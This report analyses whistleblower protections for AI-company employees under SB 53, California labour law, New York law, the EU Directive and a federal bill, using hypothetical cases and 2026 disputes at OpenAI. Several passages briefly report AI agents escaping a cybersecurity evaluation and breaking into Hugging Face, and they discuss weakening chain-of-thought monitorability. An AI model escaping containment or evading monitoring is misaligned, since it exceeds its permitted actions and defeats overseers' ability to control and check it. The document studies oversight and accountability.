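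The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. An employee who tells a regulator about a danger her company is already handling sensibly might therefore not be reporting a violation. To be protected, however, she would need only a reasonable belief that the company's response was inadequate.

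Whistleblower law for federal employees has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, so American courts have some experience interpreting it. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely, how imminent and how severe the harm was, none of which requires an employee to estimate a number of deaths.

### Five hard cases

The table below applies the four tests to five people. Each has reasonable grounds for her belief and works where the law in question applies. The first three report to an appropriate authority, and any of them in New York tell their employer first.

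| Example | SB 53 | Labor Code 1102.5 | New York | EU Directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer outside the safety team reports the skipped test | No | Yes | Yes, once the RAISE Act applies in 2027 | Yes, if the AI Act required the test | Probably not |
| A contractor who tests models reports the skipped test | Only if legally an employee | Only if legally an employee, or for some agency staff | Yes, once the RAISE Act applies in 2027 | Yes, if the AI Act required the test | Probably not |
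| An employee reports a lawful but grave danger | Only if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic | No | Yes, if it threatens public health or safety | Only if the conduct defeats the AI Act's purpose | Yes, if the company failed to respond properly |
| An employee tells an outside evaluator | No | No | No | No, unless the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel | Probably not |
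| An employee posts her concerns in public | No | No | No | In limited circumstances | No |

The engineer who found the empty results folder works on safety testing, so she has a strong claim to be a covered employee, but a colleague who designs the model's user interface and happens to open the same folder does not. In California, the difference hardly affects whether he may report the missing test, because section 1102.5 also protects him.

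The federal bill would protect him less. Breaking the company's own framework violates state law, but the only legal violations the bill covers are federal. He would have to argue that the company failed to respond to a specific danger by skipping the test, which is difficult when nobody knows what the test would have shown. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, recommends extending the bill's coverage to companies that ignore their internal safety protocols. Congress could achieve much the same by also passing the FRONTIER Act, whose July text would make compliance with a framework a federal duty.

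**Contractors** are a larger gap in California, because frontier developers often hire them to test models or attack them to find weaknesses. An early version of SB 53 covered contractors, but later amendments removed them, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Ganz and Koch still think a good lawyer could argue that the act covers some contractors, and the Institute for Law & AI sees a possible argument for people who work full-time for one company on long contracts. California's Labor Code gives this argument some support, because it generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. Testing models is hardly outside an AI company's usual business, but the code has many exceptions. Section 1102.5 also extends the meaning of "employer" to certain companies that get workers from a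 staffing agency, so a tester supplied by an agency may have protection that a freelance tester lacks.

The laws differ most over **a lawful danger**. Suppose again that the company's framework requires biological tests only for models above a certain size, and that the new model is just below it. An employee sees the model give alarmingly good advice on growing a pathogen. Section 1102.5 does not protect her, because no one has broken a rule. SB 53 protects her if she is responsible for safety and has reason to expect a catastrophe, and New York's law protects her whatever her job.

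In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. As a harder example, Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that the agents might escape and warned the government. SB 53 would probably not have protected this person, because few people would have predicted that a break-in at such a platform would cause 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. New York's law might not have applied either, because a court could find that the break-in threatened computer security but not public health or safety. The federal bill also covers dangers to national security, which would give the employee a better argument.

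**Outside evaluators** may understand a dangerous test result better than any regulator, but none of the American laws lists them as recipients. Under SB 53, a colleague who receives a report must be a covered employee with authority over the problem. However, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, is plausibly "a federal authority", so a safety researcher could take the same test result to it with much less risk than to a private group such as METR. The federal bill refers more loosely to an individual "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate, which might include an evaluator the company has hired.

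Evaluators have the same problem when they want to report something themselves. Ganz and Koch write that legislators cut protection for evaluation organisations from SB 53 at the last minute, and that a developer can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from warning a regulator. In Europe, the Directive would protect an evaluator's staff if they reported a breach of the AI Act that they discovered through their work.

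### Jacob Coxon's public warning

Jacob Coxon, a British researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, explained on X in early September 2026 why he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people who build AI honestly think it could "kill us all" before the decade is out. On 5 October he told a New York City Council hearing that the companies were "extremely reckless given the stakes" and called for slower development of the most advanced models. Several current and former employees of large AI companies have since voiced similar concerns, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*.

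Coxon's post was probably not a protected disclosure under any of the American laws, although newspapers called him a whistleblower. None of those laws protects reports made to the public. He also criticised the direction of a whole industry and, in the passages the press quoted, did not accuse Anthropic of a particular violation or describe a specific danger from one of its models. Anthropic could not dismiss him because he had already left, but an employee who posted the same statement would have taken a greater risk.

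Coxon's appearance before the council is different because both New York's law and section 1102.5 protect employees who give information to a public body that is holding a hearing. The information must still concern a violation or, in New York, a specific danger, so general testimony about the industry might not qualify. Coxon would have had a much better claim to protection if he had told the council that a named model had missed a promised test than if he had posted the same sentence on X.

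The European Directive allows some public disclosures, for instance when a breach may pose an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", or after an authority has failed to act in time. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53* cited the Directive when it asked California to protect people who go public because a case is urgent or because the company might destroy evidence, but the legislature did not add this protection. Caution is reasonable because nobody can withdraw dangerous technical details once they are online. But a law could protect a public warning without protecting the publication of a pathogen recipe, and California's law does not make this distinction.

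### How narrow should the protected group be?

Early drafts of SB 53 protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, amendments narrowed this group to employees "responsible for" the risk of critical safety incidents, according to San Francisco Public Press. In June 2025, an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended broad protection, including for contractors and third parties. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall the details of the amendments.

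Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the change to the newspaper. He argued that if too many people qualified, more of them would "take advantage of this in an unfair way", and that developers had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets and avoiding bad publicity. The Institute for Law & AI adds that people responsible for safety are often best placed to judge a risk, so their reports are likely to be better informed. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* raises the concern that the act makes it harder to lay off covered employees because they can quickly obtain a court order on fairly weak evidence. If so, companies have good reason to want few covered employees.

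The trade-secret argument against protecting more people looks weak because SB 53 protects disclosures to managers, certain colleagues and government authorities, but not to competitors or the press. It also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Protecting more people would bring the Attorney General more reports, some of them poor, but would not give anyone a new right to publish secrets.

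Section 1102.5 still lets every employee report violations, so critics sometimes overstate what the amendment took away. Luskin adds that California's courts already allow employees to sue over dismissals that offend public policy, which may help people outside the covered group. But those people lack clear statutory protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. This loss matters because an engineer who trains models may notice a dangerous new ability before the safety team does.

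Nobody yet knows how large the covered group is. The Institute for Law & AI says it might include only the staff who deal with catastrophic risks, or a substantial share of the company. Information security staff, for example, might be covered because they protect model weights, and the whistleblower chapter's list of incidents includes unauthorised access to weights that causes loss of property. A court may eventually decide who is covered, but until then employees have to choose whether to report without knowing if they are.

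Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice at work and sending an equivalent notice to remote staff, or by sending every covered employee a written notice each year and making sure they acknowledge it. An employee who is unsure whether she is covered may therefore find a clue in whether she was sent a notice. A company that sent one only to selected staff would find it awkward to argue later that one of them was not covered.

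### Good faith or reasonable cause?

A person reports in good faith if she honestly believes what she says. To have reasonable cause, she also needs facts that could lead a sensible person in her position to the same belief. Neither standard requires her to be right. An engineer who finds an empty results folder and a manager's message about reusing old scores has reasonable cause to report a violation, even if the real results later turn up on another server. Someone who reports a lunchtime rumour without checking it might have only good faith.

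Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig argues that a good-faith standard would make the protections simpler for employees, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. There is a good practical case for this, because engineers are not trained to judge whether their evidence would satisfy a court. A cautious engineer may stay silent or spend weeks collecting documents, which is itself risky. The AI Whistleblower Initiative likewise asked for explicit protection of good-faith reports about risks that later prove below the legal threshold.

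On the other hand, requiring reasonable cause discourages people from making serious accusations without checking them, and gives a small regulator fewer baseless reports to sort. It also gives companies some assurance that employees will not hand over confidential material on a hunch. The Institute for Law & AI describes the standard as generally friendly to whistleblowers, and the other four laws use much the same test. The federal bill uses the phrase "reasonably believes", though Luskin describes it as requiring only good faith.

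A good-faith requirement can also work against the employee, because it lets the company attack her motives. An engineer who had just missed a promotion might have to prove that she was not simply taking revenge. Britain removed good faith from its test for protected disclosures in 2013, though a tribunal can still reduce the compensation of someone who acted in bad faith. Under the EU Directive, motives are irrelevant. If California adopted a good-faith standard, it would need to define good faith only as honest belief.

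SB 53 combines the two standards awkwardly. A covered employee may use a large developer's anonymous internal process if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, someone could use the process as the act intends, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 when the company punishes her. The legislature could fix this by protecting every good-faith report made through the internal process, while still requiring reasonable cause for reports to the government. Companies would have little reason to object that this exposes their secrets, because the information would stay inside the company.

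For reports of violations, the choice between the standards probably matters little, since an employee can compare what the company promised with what it did. It matters more for lawful dangers, where SB 53 requires her to have a belief about the scale of a disaster that has not happened. Even a good-faith standard would not fully solve that problem, because an engineer who sees a model give usable advice on growing a pathogen may honestly have no idea whether the advice could lead to 30 injuries or 3,000.

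## Secrecy agreements, dismissals and the proof of retaliation

An engineer may never report a safety violation because she signed an agreement that seems to forbid it. The law limits such agreements, but this helps her only if she knows that hers cannot stop her from reporting. If she does report, she can still lose her job over it, even if her report meets every legal condition. The law prohibits such dismissals, but to benefit she must be able to show why the company dismissed her.

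### What a contract can forbid

AI companies generally require new employees to sign a confidentiality agreement, which covers almost anything they learn at work. Some companies also use non-disparagement clauses, in which a person promises not to criticise the company. These clauses can forbid even opinions based entirely on public facts.

Companies can use equity to enforce these promises. Employees of AI start-ups receive much of their pay as shares or similar units, which "vest" (become earned) over several years. Until the company lists on a stock exchange, holders can usually sell only in sales that it arranges. If its contracts let it cancel vested units or exclude someone from a sale, it can threaten former employees with a large loss long after they leave.

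Since 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has forbidden anyone to impede a person from telling it about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement (Rule 21F-17). A contract's wording alone can break this rule. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form that threatened staff with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without permission from the company's lawyers, although the agency knew of nobody whom the form had silenced. The rule binds unlisted companies too, but it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. A report about a skipped biological test would be protected if, for example, the company had misled its investors about the test.

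The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people, including contractors, from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, and it does not stop an employer from dismissing the person who made the disclosure. An accountant who sent confidential test logs to California's Attorney General might therefore be safe from a trade-secret lawsuit but still lose her job if a court applied the trade-secret exception in the state's general whistleblower statute.

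SB 53 bars frontier developers from adopting or enforcing any rule, policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making the disclosures the act protects. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code likewise bans policies that stop any employee from reporting violations to the authorities. A developer may still prohibit a safety tester from describing an unreleased model to journalists or outside researchers.

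The EU Whistleblower Directive goes further by protecting a person from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. She also cannot sign away her rights under the Directive. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would likewise prevent people from waiving its protections by contract. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) gives restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as the main reason for the bill.

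A clause that no court would enforce can still deter employees from reporting, because they read the contract but probably not the statute. An employee would have to pay a lawyer to learn that the clause is void, and might still hesitate to risk her savings on the lawyer's opinion. This is a good reason to penalise companies for the wording alone, as the SEC does.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. The company asked him to sign exit papers promising never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. He refused, although he expected to lose vested equity reportedly worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

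The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by senior executives including Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their non-disparagement promises, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

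The open letter by thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, known as "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", followed in June. Its signatories asked AI companies, according to Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, to:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism;
- create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators;
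- support a culture of open criticism, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
- refrain from retaliating against people who go public after official channels have failed them.

American law has since moved towards the first two requests but has not adopted the last. That request would have offered only limited help to the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, because their dispute was about private contact with outside experts rather than public statements.

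In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's older agreements had required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any financial reward for reporting. If so, the agreements probably broke Rule 21F-17, even if OpenAI never enforced them. The company responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint.

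OpenAI withdrew its exit terms about a week after a press exposé, before any regulator had acted. The exposé depended on documents and on people willing to discuss them, and former employees had a strong reason to refuse because the terms threatened their equity. The changes left the ordinary duty of confidentiality in place, and this duty became the central issue in October 2026.

### How an employee proves retaliation

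Few managers write down that they are dismissing someone because she reported the company. Whistleblower laws therefore usually divide the burden of proof between the two sides. Under SB 53, a case has four steps:

1. The employee shows that she made a protected disclosure. The engineer who told the Attorney General about the skipped test would produce her message and explain why she had reasonable cause to believe it.
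2. She shows that the company did something that harmed her. Dismissal is the plainest example, but a demotion or the loss of equity could also qualify.
3. She shows that her report was probably a "contributing factor" in that decision. It need not be the main reason. She might point to the timing, a manager's angry message, or a colleague who did the same thing without reporting anything and kept his job.
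4. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never reported.

The Institute for Law & AI calls the last step a reversal of the burden of proof. The company must meet a demanding standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, which California's jury instructions explain as "highly probable." Suppose the engineer has shown that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the judge thinks it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. The company should lose, because 60% is not highly probable.

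Section 1102.5 has the same test. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint salesman said his manager had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colours so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a shop. He reported this, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. Lower courts had often required employees to prove that the employer's stated reason was false. California's Supreme Court held that they do not have to, since the poor performance might be real and the report might still have contributed to the dismissal.

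| Law | What the employee must prove | What the employer must then prove | What she can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A protected disclosure, harm, and that the disclosure contributed to the harm | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway | Damages, an early court order, legal fees |
| EU Directive | A protected report and harm | That it had duly justified grounds for its decision | Full compensation and interim relief, as national law provides |
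| Federal bill | Much as under SB 53 | Much as under SB 53 | Reinstatement, back pay, compensation |

The EU Directive is the most favourable to employees, because once an employee proves that she made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was a response to the report. This matters most when only the company knows how it reached its decision. However, an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could try to protect herself by making a report first. This risk is manageable because the company could defend itself with performance reviews dated before the report, but a company that keeps poor records may lose a case it deserves to win.

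California's official penalty for retaliation is a weak deterrent by itself. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000, which is a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53 and about 0.6% of the equity Kokotajlo thought he would lose. A successful lawsuit could cost the company much more, since damages can include lost pay and perhaps lost equity.

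SB 53 also lets an employee ask a court for an injunction before trial, which could temporarily restore her job. For some employees this matters more than damages several years later. An engineer on a common type of American work visa, for example, may have only 60 days to find another employer or leave the country. In deciding on the injunction, the court must consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from asserting their rights. The company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

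The federal bill would require employees to complain first to the Department of Labor, which would investigate. If the department had not reached a final decision after 180 days, the employee could bring a new case in federal court. American whistleblower statutes for industries such as finance usually work this way. The investigation is free for the employee, which helps people who cannot afford a lawsuit, but six months is a long wait for someone without a salary.

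**Deadlines** for complaining about retaliation differ widely. They normally start when the employer acts or tells the employee of its decision. In California, an employee generally has one year to complain to the Labor Commissioner and three years to sue. The federal bill follows the procedure of an aviation law that allows 90 days, whereas the general federal law on workplace safety allows only 30. The EU Directive leaves deadlines to member states, and a German employee normally has three weeks to challenge a dismissal in court. An employee who misses the deadline while negotiating severance could lose the case without a judge considering its merits.

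### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The fullest account comes from the Wall Street Journal, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

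All three had argued that companies should keep AI systems easy to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this text, called the chain of thought, to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies discussed new designs for models that would reason longer but write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni sent it to about two dozen OpenAI colleagues. By August he and others had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

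Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. Later that month, its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings held at the same time.

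The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, that the article harmed their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Korbak says OpenAI told him only orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter says that OpenAI was still working out its rules for such an investigation and that he tried to follow them. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.

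Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and she says she later asked the IT department to remove that access, without success. Her phone showed the executive's messages mixed in with her own, according to Financial Express. She opened a sensitive one by accident, and the letter says she told the executive within minutes.

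OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Its statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduces, describes a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' letter covered. In it, OpenAI also says that it encourages spirited debate about safety and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that the researchers had broken policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" (quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*), again without publishing details. It said that Signal was not an approved channel but was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that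 it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

Both sides agree that OpenAI investigated a suspected leak, that Korbak and Balesni were in contact with Greenblatt, and that Wang had access to an executive's email. They also agree that all three employees had openly argued for safety measures and that OpenAI dismissed them. They dispute whether confidential information went to people who should not have had it, whether the rules were clear at the time, and why OpenAI chose dismissal.

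### Would the researchers win under SB 53?

The dismissed researchers' contact with Greenblatt and METR would probably not be legally protected. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who said that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He reserved judgement on whether the dismissals were right, because nobody outside the company knew what the researchers had shared.

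They would have a better argument if they relied on what they told managers inside OpenAI, since all three worked on safety and so probably qualify as covered employees. But unless they were reporting a violation, they would need to have described a specific danger. A warning that "companies should not build models that think in private" may be wise but too general. Balesni would have a much stronger claim if he told a manager that a particular unreleased model was becoming impossible to monitor and explained how this could lead to a disaster.

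A warning reported in the press shows what a stronger claim might look like, because it concerned an identifiable practice and a foreseeable danger. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Constantin does not say that either employee was among the three OpenAI dismissed.

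Dismissal is an undisputed harm, so the next question would be whether protected concerns contributed to it. The timing fits both accounts, since the researchers campaigned throughout the summer and the leak investigation began in September. The researchers themselves write that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, which counts in the company's favour because it evidently did not dismiss everyone who agreed with Wang.

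The most useful evidence would probably be how OpenAI treated the other employees it questioned. If someone who had not campaigned for safety used Signal in the same way and received only a warning, a court might well infer retaliation. If OpenAI also dismissed employees who had never raised concerns, and did so for similar breaches, its explanation would be much more credible. The company has not disclosed this information publicly.

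Motives may also be mixed. A manager might have resented Balesni's campaign and also sincerely believed that he was careless with secrets. SB 53 accounts for this by requiring only that a protected concern contributed to the decision. But the researchers' safety work consisted partly of talking to outsiders, so the part the law protects is hard to separate from the rest. If a manager distrusted Balesni only because he talked to Greenblatt too often, the dismissal was probably lawful, even if the two discussed only safety.

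If the researchers showed that protected concerns had contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would need much more than it has said in public. It would have to produce the policies, show who broke them and when, and convince the court that it would have dismissed three people for the same conduct if they had no record of criticism. Its public case against Wang looks the weakest, because it does not object to her access. However, it says the breach went further than the letter describes, and it may have unpublished evidence.

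On the public evidence, the researchers would probably find it harder to show that they had made a protected disclosure than to answer OpenAI's reasons. The European presumption of retaliation would not help them here, because it too applies only after an employee shows that her report was protected.

No lawsuit, retaliation complaint or official finding about the dismissals appears to have become public by late November. The three researchers probably have until October 2027 to file a complaint with California's Labor Commissioner and until October 2029 to sue. Constantin reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face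 attack won't settle whether the dismissals were retaliation, because the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not rely on the state's whistleblower laws.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR, but so far it has not. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The agreements make it less likely that OpenAI wanted to stop working with METR, but they don't show why it dismissed three of its own employees.

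### Secrets worth keeping

A company may invoke secrecy to hide a skipped test, but it can also have a legitimate reason for secrecy. A new model's design is valuable to competitors and foreign governments, and an expert might pass on the central idea in a single message. According to the Hindustan Times reprint, Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access" but still told its employees not to share model architectures with them.

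OpenAI also had reason to worry about spying. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, whom it charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. No court has yet ruled on the charge. NDTV reports that employees had complained for years that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, and that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

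OpenAI may therefore have been tightening its rules for reasons unrelated to the researchers' views. That would explain why it dismissed people for conduct they say was normal a month earlier, and it would support their complaint that nobody had told them about the new limits. A company can change its rules on outside contacts, but dismissing people for breaking a rule it had not yet announced is harder to justify.

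A similar dispute arose in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal. He has also said the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending its board a memo about weak security. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. Outsiders could not settle this case at the time either, because they had not seen the document.

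A judge can seal documents, or let only lawyers and independent experts read them, so OpenAI could prove a leak without publishing the design. But a protective order cannot recover deleted Signal messages, which might have shown whether the researchers gave away secrets. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They protect secrets if someone steals a phone, but they may also have deleted the best evidence in his defence.

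Employers could avoid some of this uncertainty by giving dismissed employees written reasons. OpenAI could have told Korbak which message it objected to, when he sent it and which rule the message broke, without repeating what it said. A lawyer could then have used the letter to judge, before the deadline for filing a complaint, whether he had a case.

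## Reporting channels inside AI companies

Most people who report wrongdoing seem to tell their own employer first. According to the SEC's 2021 report, about three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received its awards had already tried to raise the matter internally. *AI Companies*, an appeal to developers by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), cites this figure. An engineer who finds a possible safety violation at an AI company will therefore probably report it to someone inside the company before she considers going to the Attorney General.

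An internal channel is the company's procedure for handling a safety report, such as an engineer's report that a manager reused old biological test scores instead of running the test again. Someone other than the manager must receive the report and keep the engineer's name from him. Someone who understands biological testing must then decide whether the old scores could stand in for new ones. If they could not, the company has to run the test and perhaps withdraw the model until it has the results. Someone also has to tell the engineer what happened, because otherwise she cannot judge whether to take the matter further.

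Assessing a report can conflict with protecting its author's identity. The expert best able to assess the report may work closely with the manager, and the more detail the expert receives, the easier it becomes to guess who wrote it.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees, who are the employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees must believe in good faith that their information indicates a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks other employees can most likely use the process too, but only to report violations. Smaller frontier developers do not have to provide such a process.

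Every month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. If that person is anonymous, the company needs a way to exchange messages with them without revealing their identity, such as a website that gives them a case number and a password.

The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes these as summaries, but the act refers to the disclosures and responses themselves, so directors may read an employee's own words.

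If a whistleblower accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the report with that person. This narrow exception does not expressly forbid the company from telling the accused officer about the report in some other way, and it does not mention the officer's deputies or managers below that rank.

SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and does not require the company to tell the state about a report, even a well-founded one. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, commenting on an early draft of the bill, warned that the vague requirement of a "reasonable" process would let companies set up minimal systems. It asked for minimum standards and a duty to pass serious risks on to regulators, but the legislature adopted neither.

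A company that fails to run the internal process faces only the Labor Code's fines, which are much smaller than the act's $1 million penalty. The quarterly reports may be a stronger incentive, because a director who has received a written warning about a skipped test will find it hard to claim later that nobody told the board.

### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI (2024) was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. OpenAI (2026) replaced that three-page version with a 13-page policy dated 12 January. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new version was the most comprehensive policy that any frontier AI company had made public. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its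 rules for managing severe risks.

| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Breaches of law or company policy, and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| Main recipient | The Compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anonymous route | The "Integrity Line", which allows two-way messages | A reporting system from the company NAVEX |
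| People who are not employees | Contractors and anyone else providing services | Apparently also research partners and outside evaluators |

OpenAI handles reports of "misconduct" differently from "AI safety concerns". If an employee reports misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who gathers documents and interviews those involved. The employee should hear back within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

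When an employee raises an AI safety concern at OpenAI, Compliance asks internal or outside experts whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. Compliance may conclude that they did, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, and promises only to tell the employee when it is over.

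The lighter procedure makes sense for disagreements over whether a model's safeguards are strong enough, because interviewing witnesses will not settle them. Whether a test was skipped, though, is a question of fact and possibly of law. Yet OpenAI gives "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of an AI safety concern, which puts it under the lighter procedure.

The same policy counts violations of AI safety law as misconduct, and skipping a promised test violates SB 53, so an OpenAI employee who discovered a skipped test could use either procedure. It would help to say in the first sentence of her report that she suspects a violation of SB 53, because Compliance would then find it harder to treat the report as a difference of opinion. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by listing breaches of its legally binding framework as misconduct.

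A smaller mismatch is that OpenAI defines good faith as a "reasonable belief", which is closer to SB 53's stricter standard for protection against retaliation than to its standard for using the internal process.

### Who controls the process?

Under OpenAI's first policy, reports went through the legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* called this a major conflict of interest, because the same lawyers would defend the company if the employee took her complaint elsewhere. OpenAI's compliance team now runs the Integrity Line and tracks each case. Employees can still report misconduct to the legal department, and a team called Security Legal is one of those that may lead an investigation.

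AIWI welcomed the change but found it unclear how independent Compliance is from the legal department, human resources and senior executives. The policy does not explain who appoints or supervises the head of Compliance. Investigators discuss their findings with human resources and then with "the appropriate manager", who helps decide the outcome. This is ordinary practice for a harassment complaint, but it works less well for a safety complaint if the manager's superiors wanted the model released on time.

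OpenAI's policy gives an employee no way to appeal an outcome she disagrees with. Compliance can take her concern to the board's safety committee, but she cannot take it there herself under the policy. By AIWI's count, the policy also omits four of SB 53's requirements: monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, a yearly notice of employees' rights, and a separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do all of these things without having written them down, and the act binds the company whatever its policy contains. But an employee who reads only the policy would not know that she can expect an update every month.

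OpenAI goes further than the law in other respects. It lets contractors use the channel, although they should usually go to their own employer first if no OpenAI employee is involved and there is no emergency. It also tells staff that they may report to an outside authority without notifying the company, and refers them to the California Attorney General's hotline. But only the appendix for the European Union mentions former employees, so an American researcher who realises a month after leaving that a test never took place has no clear right to use the channel.

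The same document lists "using non-approved communication channels" as misconduct, a rule relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

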